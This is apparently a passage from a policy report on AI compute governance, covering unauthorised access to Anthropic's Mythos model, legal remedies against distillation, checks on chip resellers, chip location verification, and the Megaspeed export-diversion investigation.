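A provider also has contractors of its own. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because it can find and exploit software flaws. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online group had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic.

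Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended beyond it. The users told Bloomberg that they had not used Mythos for hacking, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Anthropic's statement suggests that it may have learned of the access from the journalists. Vetting the organisations that applied for Mythos did not prevent this, because the users got in through a vendor working on Anthropic's models, not through a customer.

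### Remedies and how far they reach

Account termination is the fastest remedy, and a provider can use it without going to court, but users can switch to other accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to another pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together, and it can demand proof of identity from users it finds suspicious. Termination also can't undo training already done.

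A *contract claim* works best against whoever accepted the terms, which is usually the proxy service. Under US agency law, a concealed principal is generally bound by a contract that its agent made with its authority, so a developer that instructed a proxy service to open accounts for it could be bound by the provider's terms. This rule would not apply to a developer that only bought access from a reseller acting on its own behalf, although the provider might argue that the developer had induced the reseller to break its contract. Collecting damages would be more realistic from Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, than from a start-up with no assets outside China.

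Computer-misuse law is of limited use against customers who break a provider's rules. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information on a computer do not violate the act merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. A customer with a valid account who breaks the rule against distillation may therefore be outside the act. The case is much stronger against someone who uses stolen login keys or returns after an explicit ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms was not enough for liability, but that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was. The act also covers conspiracy, so it can reach a principal if the provider or a prosecutor can prove that the principal knew what its proxy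 service was doing.

Trade-secret law extends liability furthest beyond the intermediary. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who acquired it knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means such as misrepresentation. A developer that bought transcripts from a dishonest reseller could therefore be liable even if it never opened an account itself. The law can also apply to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States.

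Showing that there was a secret is difficult because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public and its commercial terms give customers ownership of them. The model's full reasoning is a better candidate, because Anthropic takes steps to hide it. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) also gives some support for treating bulk collection differently from ordinary use. In that case, the Eleventh Circuit held that copying a large part of an insurance database could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer accused of distillation would probably argue that distillation is reverse engineering, which the act allows, but using fraudulent accounts would weaken that defence.

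A provider that wins its case may still be unable to stop the distilled model from being used. A court can order the company to stop using it, but several of the accused developers publish their models' weights, so copies would remain in circulation. The export control on model weights that BIS removed in November 2026 would not have prevented this, because it covered only unpublished weights.

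## Vetting, contracting with and monitoring an intermediary

Nobody can recover much once smuggled chips have reached their user or a rented cluster has trained a model, so an overseer has the best chance of controlling an intermediary before anyone signs or pays. The seven steps below run from the first enquiry to the years after delivery. A seller can use them to check a reseller, and a developer can use them, with small changes, to check a firm that buys or rents on its behalf.

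Much of the detail comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The guidance is advisory, and BIS does not expect companies to drop effective checks they already have. But a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had no knowledge of a diversion.

The US government considered identity checks by compute providers well before 2025. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers, chiefly to stop hackers from renting American servers. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed bank-style checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. President Biden's order that October added a duty to report foreigners who trained large models on US clouds. Commerce published a draft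 rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office. The draft put the burden on American cloud companies, while the November 2026 rule puts no such burden on them.

### 1. Identify the beneficial owners

An ownership check starts with the company register and follows each shareholder upwards until the chain ends in named people. BIS advises sellers to check when the customer was incorporated, ask a new customer for its business licence, and find out where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The evidence is good enough when a source the intermediary doesn't control, such as its bank, confirms the same owners. The 2024 draft counted anyone who held 25% of a company or had substantial control over it as an owner. Control matters more than shareholding when someone is hiding their role, because a person with 10% of the shares can still lend the company all its money and choose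 its directors.

A company register extract usually costs little, but tracing owners through several offshore companies can take a law firm weeks. It is harder in some countries. Ryan Fedasiuk, a think-tank researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, said Brazil has less stringent rules on disclosing who operates a company. The owners of American companies can also be hard to identify, because the US Treasury exempted these companies in March 2025 from reporting their owners to it.

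Searching the Entity List for the customer's name may not be enough. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applied the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS (2025) then suspended this rule until 9 November 2026 and may prolong the suspension. A seller should confirm whether the rule is in force.

A supplier that knows who owns an intermediary may not know who the real customer is. Ho and Li ran Janford Realtor from Tampa. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the company collected $3.89 million by wire from China. A supplier could have identified both men without knowing whom they were buying for.

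### 2. Test the business case

A genuine buyer can explain what the chips are for, where they will run and who is paying. The warning signs BIS lists include a home address, a virtual office given as the end user's premises, a freight company named as the final recipient, and a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space. Other signs on the list are weak by themselves. One is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022. This is true of most AI start-ups, so it is a reason to ask questions rather than refuse the order.

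The electricity an order would need is a good test because the arithmetic takes minutes and a power supply is hard to invent. Take the roughly $2.5 billion of servers that the declared buyer in the Super Micro case, reportedly OBON, bought:

- Number of servers: $2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 ≈ 8,300
- Power for the servers: 8,300 × 10 kW ≈ 83 MW
- Adding 20% for cooling and other losses: about 100 MW

The price is rounded up from the $281,000 per server in one of Greg Lui's orders. Nvidia's specification for its own eight-chip H100 server gives a maximum of 10.2 kW. The 20% assumes an efficient site, and a less efficient one that needed 50% instead would bring the total to about 125 MW. If OBON had bought only newer servers, at $540,000 and about 14 kW each, it would have needed just under 80 MW. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion much.

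Engadget reports that officials also put the requirement at 100 MW and say OBON didn't have that capacity. It adds that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running. If the total is 300 MW, the start-up would have used a third of it.

A seller should run this check on everything a customer has ordered, because a single order looks far more plausible than the total. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China within weeks would need only about 20 MW. The 750 servers that Tommy Shad English tried to order would need about 9 MW on the same assumptions, so a site built for them could fall below the 10 MW at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny.

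The check can't catch a buyer that has enough power to run the chips but diverts them anyway, and two buyers could show their sellers the same empty hall. To deal with the second problem, the seller can ask the data centre's operator how much of its capacity is already promised to others. If a building is unfinished, the seller can deliver in instalments as the power comes on. This does little harm to an honest buyer, which couldn't have used the servers earlier, although a lender may want them as security sooner.

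### 3. Fix the mandate in writing

For a sale, BIS suggests that the customer sign a certificate listing the items, the delivery and installation addresses, and each party's name, address, role, headquarters location and ultimate parent's headquarters location. The customer should also state whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent them out. Licence requirements depend on the country of installation. Holland & Knight point out that the November 2026 rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates unless only pre-approved companies take part.

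A principal's contract with an intermediary should set the quantity, the maximum price, the permitted suppliers and sites, and an end date. It should forbid subletting without consent and require the intermediary to identify the principal to any supplier or regulator that asks. It should also list the permitted tools. Riva, an FBI contractor, used an NSO tool that the FBI says it had not approved.

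A lawyer can draft the certificate in a few hours. A signature is only limited evidence that the statement is true, as English's allegedly false certification shows. But the certificate makes a later excuse harder, because it is easier to prove that a named person signed an untrue statement about an address than to prove what that person intended.

### 4. Pass the duties down to subcontractors

The people who store, ship, install or sublet the equipment may never see the main contract. BIS therefore recommends that the customer promise to follow the EAR and to impose the same requirements on its own customers and on anyone who later receives the items (a *flow-down* clause). Copies of the signed subcontracts, unlike a general assurance, are good evidence that the customer has imposed them.

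In many legal systems only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the subcontract should expressly allow the original seller or the principal to enforce it too. It should also forbid further subcontracting without consent. Otherwise, in a chain of five companies, the duties may bind only the first two.

Resellers often resist naming their customers because they reasonably fear that the supplier might sell to those customers directly. They can give the names to an independent auditor, or to a compliance team at the supplier that is barred from sharing them with sales staff. Either arrangement has drawbacks, but they are much less serious than not knowing who has the servers.

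### 5. Secure audit, suspension and record-keeping rights

An audit clause should let the overseer visit at short notice, choose which machines to test and see them running. It should cover customer contracts, payment records and login records as well as the hardware, and it should let the overseer choose the auditor. BIS recommends site visits or independent certified auditors to confirm what a data centre has declared, but it does not say who pays.

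A data centre or a model provider can cut off access, while a chip seller can hold back later deliveries, repairs and software support. The contract should allow suspension when the intermediary fails to answer a question within, say, ten days. Without such a clause, the overseer may hesitate for fear of a lawsuit, and if it must first prove diversion, it will usually act too late.

Deposits need similar care because a seller that has already taken the money, as in the English case, has a reason to approve the order. Having a neutral third party hold the deposit until the checks are complete would remove that incentive.

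The EAR generally require exporters to keep records for five years. The file should contain the orders, certificates, serial numbers, delivery papers, payments and any log of who used the machines. Someone other than the intermediary should keep a copy, because a front company can close and its records can disappear.

### 6. Confirm delivery

An invoice address is poor evidence of where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, yet only 1% of the chips are used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most of the chips sold on paper to Singapore go straight to other countries. Shipping papers are somewhat better evidence if someone compares them with the order, which can expose mislabelled goods. Dennis reports that Hao Global's H100s and H200s left the United States labelled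 as "adapter modules" and "computer servers".

Good evidence starts with the manufacturer sending a list of serial numbers directly from the factory to the overseer. An independent inspector then visits soon after the machines arrive, picks some at random from the list and watches them start up. In the Super Micro case, a visit after a month would probably have been too late. If a visit costs $15,000, an invented but plausible figure, it adds 0.05% to a $30 million order.

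Checks before shipment can also help. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a third-party laboratory reviews each licensed shipment to China of chips such as the H200. The laboratory can confirm what is being shipped, but it can't track the chips after they leave.

### 7. Re-check after changes of ownership or use

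The intermediary should have to report a new owner, director, site, large tenant or lender within a fixed number of days. A missed payment or the early end of a lease should also prompt a review, since the equipment may soon pass to someone else. Automatic alerts from a company register cost little and catch some changes that the intermediary doesn't report.

A dishonest intermediary won't report the change that matters, so the overseer also needs to repeat the earlier steps on a fixed schedule, at least once a year. For rented compute, every three months would be safer, because a tenant can train a model and leave within a year. The repeat review should start with usage and payment records, because an intermediary asked whether anything has changed can easily say no.

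### Comparing ways to monitor

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper certificate | What the buyer promised and who signed | Liars sign too | Very low |
| Site visit | What was in the building that day | The host can prepare | Travel and staff time |
| Serial-number audit | Whether labels match the seller's list | Labels come off | Added to a visit |
| Power and network data | Whether machines are running, and how hard | Doesn't identify the user | Low once the operator agrees |
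| Location verification | Roughly where a genuine chip is | Doesn't identify the user; the chip must be on | Low per chip once built |

*US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (News, 2026) reports that the indictment described people using hairdryers to move labels from real servers to dummies, which makes serial numbers less reliable evidence that servers are real. An auditor should combine methods so that a single trick can't defeat them all. The 2,107 servers that Super Micro's compliance team counted would draw about 21 MW at full load, while non-working replicas draw nothing. If the buyer had claimed the servers were in use, the electricity meter would have exposed the replicas. But if it had said they were awaiting installation, the auditor would have had to plug some in, because the meter reading would have proved nothing.

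Someone also needs to record what is found on a site visit. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* relays a report that Indonesian police found server racks but no processors at Megaspeed's local office. The police say they have conducted no search. Without a signed and dated inspection record, an outsider can't tell which account is right.

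### How location verification works

One method estimates a chip's distance from the time it takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the idea with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher in compute governance. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce, which establishes its identity. The delay then limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

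maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The chip could be in a data centre in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it appear nearer than it is.

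Slow networks make chips look farther away than they are, so the landmark has to send repeated requests and use the fastest response. Northern Vietnam and southern China would be hard to tell apart from a landmark in Hanoi, because a 600 km circle around it includes both. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another computer respond in its place. A chip in Malaysia also passes the location check when a Chinese developer rents it, because the chip is where it is supposed to be.

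### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of this monitoring by law. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of the approved version differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the bill did not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, accepted some existing business practices as sufficient, and let the commerce secretary waive parts of it. The House committee on China, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, said that the bill required location verification. Both accounts could be true if the bill requires location verification but does not specify the method.

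By November the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the final package, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland says the act calls for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Inventory monitoring could mean much less than a signed and timed reply from each chip.

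Nvidia already has its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The data centre installs a small program that reports each processor's condition to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, processors also produce signed measurements of their firmware, and a remote service checks these measurements daily or on request. The checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin processors, so they don't cover the H100s and H200s in several of the smuggling cases. According to Nvidia's technical description, the software groups machines by the location under which the customer enrolled them. The description doesn't explain how the software would detect a false location.

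Nvidia first presented the software as optional, but in November it decided to require it from foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens if a company refuses. An overseer can't rely on the requirement until Nvidia settles those points.

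There are three main objections to monitoring inside the chip:

- Security. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. This is a strong argument against a remote off switch. It is weaker against location verification, which needs a signed reply and a clock but no power to control the chip.
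- Privacy. Usage data could show a supplier, or a government that obtained the data, when a company was training a large model. Nvidia replies that its program is read-only, collects only machine data, and has published source code that customers can inspect. That lets customers see what they are sending, but some would rather not send it. A timing check needs none of this usage data, so a regulator could require one without the other.
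- Feasibility. An industry group that includes Nvidia said that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible, according to Eastland. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. A demonstration is not a worldwide system, but it makes "impossible" hard to defend, and so does Nvidia's own decision to make location software compulsory.

### How much BIS can inspect

BIS can't carry out enough end-use checks to replace checks by sellers. Researchers and journalists reported in 2023 and 2024 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. At two visits a week, one officer would make about 100 a year. Worldwide, BIS was completing somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year in the early 2020s, on every kind of controlled item. The staffing and worldwide figures both predate the November 2026 rule, and a current count for the region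 is not readily available.

An officer also needs the host country's cooperation. Singapore's prime minister said his government could facilitate US checks, though it does not enforce other countries' export controls. The company may get more warning of a check arranged through another government than of a visit from an auditor with a contractual right to arrive the next morning.

The November rule will add to BIS's workload, because the agency now has to decide licence applications for five more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for not making clear how it will measure success. Fedasiuk supports the rule but thinks its success depends entirely on enforcement. Sellers and data centres will have to do most of the checking for the near future.

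### What a small buyer can do

For most small buyers, such as a university laboratory or a start-up with ten employees, the safest choice is to rent from a large, established cloud company in their own name. They can't send auditors to Johor or negotiate a supplier's standard contract, and renting directly leaves them no intermediary to supervise. In Southeast Asia, renting from a US provider also avoids some of the licensing delay. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links and says the rules will affect customers of US clouds less.

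A small buyer that must use a reseller can still do the following in a day or two:

- Ask the manufacturer, using contact details from its own website, whether the reseller is authorised.
- Search the US government's free Consolidated Screening List for the reseller, its owners and its address.
- Write a one-page mandate with the quantity, price, location and end user.
- Pay the balance only after checking the serial numbers with the manufacturer and seeing the machines run.
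- Keep its own copies of everything.

Small buyers should also expect suspicion, because an honest start-up looks much like a front company. It is new, has little online presence, may work from a shared office and has never bought advanced chips. A buyer can answer most of a seller's questions with an ownership chart, a lease or hosting contract, evidence of available power and a bank letter about the source of the money. A buyer that can't produce these documents for a large order probably isn't ready to receive the chips.

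## Investigating a suspected diversion: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company, passed Nvidia's vetting, which covered several of the steps above, but US authorities came to suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and by early December 2026 no government had announced charges against it. The case is worth studying because the authorities and Nvidia had to decide whom to tell and what to stop, often without knowing what the others were doing.

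### Renting chips to Alibaba

A Chinese gaming company spun off Megaspeed in 2023. A British Virgin Islands company belonging to Alice Huang sold Megaspeed to its current Singaporean owner the same year. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* gives the sale date as 10 November. Four days after the sale, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner, a company that uses Nvidia's equipment to sell AI computing power. Huang was Megaspeed's chief executive when investigators interviewed her in 2025.

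Nvidia said in October 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Shareholder nationality is little evidence of who controls a company when a former owner is running it. Singapore later barred Alice Huang from the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

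Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to her), testified that the vetting looked at Megaspeed's engineers, financing, land, power and customer commitments. Those commitments came from Alibaba, so Nvidia seems to have known early that a Chinese company would use much of the compute. Megaspeed signed a rental agreement with a unit of Alibaba in January 2024. Alibaba paid in June, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing chips into Malaysia and Indonesia.

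The US government had long allowed such rentals, although BIS now argues that its 2023 rule prohibited some of them. That dispute is about who used the chips, while the diversion allegation is that some of the hardware itself went to China.

Reuters obtained 110 contracts, orders and financing agreements with Chinese customers from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, linked to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026) points out that the documents do not show that anyone shipped equipment to China illegally, or that Chinese firms actually used the processors remotely.

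The total is also an unreliable measure of how much hardware Megaspeed received. Bloomberg reviewed trade records and put Megaspeed's purchases at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. The Apex deposit and a separate $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips both work out to about $3.45 million per system, so the total may count some of the same machines twice, once when Megaspeed ordered them and once when it promised them to a customer.

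### The main events

On the night of 16–17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments published a joint statement about the case, which Business Today summarises. The statement is the main official source for the American side of events.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce starts investigating after its monitoring picks up suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| February 2025 | Singapore starts its own investigation | Singapore's government |
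| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement; a summary of testimony gives October |
| 24 June 2025 | US agents and Singaporean police carry out an end-use check | Joint statement; Singapore's government for the day |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts the agents | His testimony; unnamed officials for the month and details |
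| By September 2025 | The Justice Department takes over | Joint statement; unnamed officials for the reason |
| June 2025 to early 2026 | Chips continue to reach Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary | Press reports and trade records; Nvidia says it had permission |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List | Published rule |
| 1–3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang and the general counsel testify to Congress | Transcript, hearing and committee summaries |

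### When to tell the seller, and other governments

An investigator who suspects a diversion usually needs the seller's help, because the seller and its server makers hold the serial numbers and delivery records. But the seller learns from the request which customer is under suspicion, and may warn that customer.

Nvidia already knew that Megaspeed was under investigation when Commerce asked it for evidence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. KSL's *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* reports that he also told them he had a relationship with Megaspeed's head, Alice Huang, from late 2024 to early 2026. He denies giving her sensitive information. US officials suspect her of working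 for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Even if that suspicion is wrong, Nvidia was supplying evidence about a company whose head was close to its own chief executive.

Investigators can't be expected to discover every such relationship, but they can ask the seller to share the request with only a few named people, have each of them declare any connection with the customer, and order the company to preserve its messages. A preservation order might have mattered here, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists testimony that Huang routinely deletes his messages. Nothing published so far establishes that he deleted evidence.

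American investigators apparently shared too little information with Singapore. Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, but its government says it first learned of the US government's interest on the day of the June check. In July it asked for American help getting information from Super Micro for several investigations, including this one. It repeated the request to the Justice Department in September and says it received "limited information or assistance". Super Micro says Megaspeed was never its customer or end user.

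Once Singapore and the United States had inspected Megaspeed together, the reasons that can justify keeping a foreign government out of an inquiry, above all the risk of a leak, were weak. Singapore could ask what Megaspeed had declared, and the United States could find out what American suppliers had sent, so each held documents that would have helped the other.

### What an inspection means

In December 2025 Megaspeed said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Malaysia's ministry has since replied that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that its visits were routine monitoring. Neither BIS nor Nvidia has published a full account of what it counted.

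If the inspectors had given Megaspeed a signed record after each visit, the company would have had to quote the record or explain why it didn't.

Nvidia's visits had the same weakness. Nvidia had told the US government how many chips it saw in Megaspeed's data centres. In November 2025 Bloomberg told Nvidia that, according to trade records, Megaspeed's subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more. Nvidia then visited separate warehouses and, according to one of its officials, confirmed that they held boards containing Blackwell chips. The official would not say how many. It is unclear whether Nvidia already knew about the warehouses.

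A journalist with customs data had found a gap that several site visits had missed, or at least had not explained. Storing unused boards in a warehouse is not diversion, but Nvidia had said publicly, days or weeks earlier, that the chips were "where they are supposed to be". It could hardly have known that without an inventory of every site.

### The general counsel's contact with Commerce

In the late summer of 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, learned by email that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter told House investigators he understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He said he spoke to Alice Huang and a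 Megaspeed lawyer, then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who directed him to the enforcement officials. By his account, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to give out information about an ongoing investigation.

The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported further details that the testimony does not settle. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays the Times report, Teter emailed the agents in August and wrote that Kessler had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

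The joint statement confirms that the Justice Department took the lead, but says this followed the June end-use check. Both accounts fit the dates. They differ over whether the transfer was a normal step towards a criminal case or a response to Teter's contact, and the evidence published so far doesn't show which is right.

If the newspaper is right, the agents behaved well, and the transfer was a reasonable fix because it moved the case away from the agency whose head had spoken to the lawyer. Kessler's referral was the mistake, even if he meant nothing by it, because agents who receive an email naming their own superior have to wonder whether he wants them to cooperate. Kessler could have sent Teter to a government lawyer outside the investigation and made a written record of the call.

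Teter's motives are less clear. He told the committee that one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He and Kessler also continued to work together. In early 2026, by Teter's account, Kessler gave him draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China, and Teter collected comments on them from Chinese companies, including Alibaba. It was unwise to seek comments through a lawyer whose company was a likely witness in a criminal inquiry, and to include Alibaba, the main customer of the firm under investigation, although asking industry about a draft is common.

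### Whether to halt shipments

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed before any government told it to. Huang testified that the June 2025 decision followed a site visit at which Megaspeed seemed not to want Nvidia's staff to look at some of the boxes. According to the House committee's summary, Teter ordered the block in October. There may have been two steps, such as an informal stop and then a wider one, but nobody has explained why the dates differ.

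Nvidia did not mention the block in its public statements that October. It said that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products, and that the government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed. Both statements could be true, but together they would have led most readers to think that Nvidia was still willing to sell to Megaspeed.

Chips kept arriving in Malaysia after the June listing. Speedmatrix received large shipments for the next eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The Business Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips in November 2025 alone, shipped by a company that assembles Nvidia's hardware.

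Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission. But its fuller explanation was that the permission allowed it to honour its warranty and replace failed parts. It is hard to see how that could cover 17,544 chips in a month.

The way the block worked is a more likely explanation. Nvidia says it won't approve a server maker's sale if the maker names a blocked company as the buyer. But Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told server makers about the block. A server maker that didn't know about the block would have had no reason to point out that an order was for Megaspeed's subsidiary.

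Investigators may deliberately let deliveries continue because a shipment they can follow may lead them to the end user, but they risk losing track of it. The choice also depends on whether the suspect knows about the inquiry. A sudden halt might have warned Megaspeed before 24 June 2025, but it would have revealed little after agents inspected the company and questioned its chief executive that day.

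Without a public listing, BIS could have told Nvidia and each of its server makers that they needed a licence to supply Megaspeed. If BIS let the shipments continue in order to trace them, someone should have approved that in writing, with a limit on the number of chips. No such approval has become public, though one may exist.

### How to treat subsidiaries

Blocking a parent company has little effect if its subsidiaries do the buying. Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in the year to June 2025. Teter said Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, but the committee's summary gives no date for the block.

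Commerce finally blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies together. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* names the six as Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). Apex belongs to Alibaba, which calls the listing "erroneous" and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Commerce should have separate evidence about Apex because blacklisting a customer goes further than blacklisting subsidiaries, and a tenant may not control the chips it rents.

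Tracing payments can reveal links that a company register leaves out. In August 2026 a Malaysian developer served MSFusion with a default notice for RM225.9 million it owed on land for a planned data centre. MSFusion had paid in full by 9 September. The developer did not say in its announcement where the money came from, which an investigator would want to know.

Megaspeed's landlords have complicated the case by acting on their own. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities in February 2026 and gave another tenant 68.4 megawatts that had been set aside for Megaspeed. DayOne, which leases 18 megawatts to Speedmatrix, told its banks in November that it would end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*.

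A rack of 72 of the newest Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the 18 megawatts at DayOne's site could run about 10,000 chips. The November 2025 delivery alone would need about 32 megawatts before cooling. Unless Megaspeed has other sites, many of those chips must be in storage or somewhere else. Ending a lease protects the landlord but makes the tenant move its machines, so investigators should ask for a supervised count before the servers leave the building.

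### Who decides when agencies disagree

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense and State Departments and the US Trade Representative had pushed for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Head Topics' *Lutnick faces Senate testimony over Nvidia chip sales to China*. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

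The formal rules give Commerce less power than Bessent's remark implies. Under the EAR, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, can add a company to the list by majority vote. Three of those five would have been enough to list Megaspeed, and the Trade Representative has no vote. However, Commerce chairs the committee, and the 30-day deadline for a vote starts only when the chair circulates a proposal. It would help to know whether anyone formally proposed listing Megaspeed and, if so, what happened to the proposal.

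Commerce had added no companies to its blacklist since October 2025 and had also held off listing DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The delay in listing Megaspeed is therefore weak evidence that anyone was protecting that company in particular, though it suggests a wider reluctance to use the list.

Critics also doubt how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that it omits a footnote that would extend the restrictions to more foreign-made goods, which matters because most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. BIS rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker ones. For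 advanced chips, the practical change is that BIS will now refuse licences by default.

Several facts raise fair questions about independence but do not establish interference. Before Howard Lutnick became commerce secretary, he ran an investment bank that held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, the day of the listing. President Trump had called in to the board's meeting, and senior officials had assured the company that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

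Prosecutors have since sent Nvidia subpoenas, treating it as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the company a "good corporate citizen" and said it was not a target, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). That may be accurate, but a prosecutor who later found evidence against Nvidia would have to contradict him publicly. Senior officials would do better to say nothing about a witness until the investigation is over.

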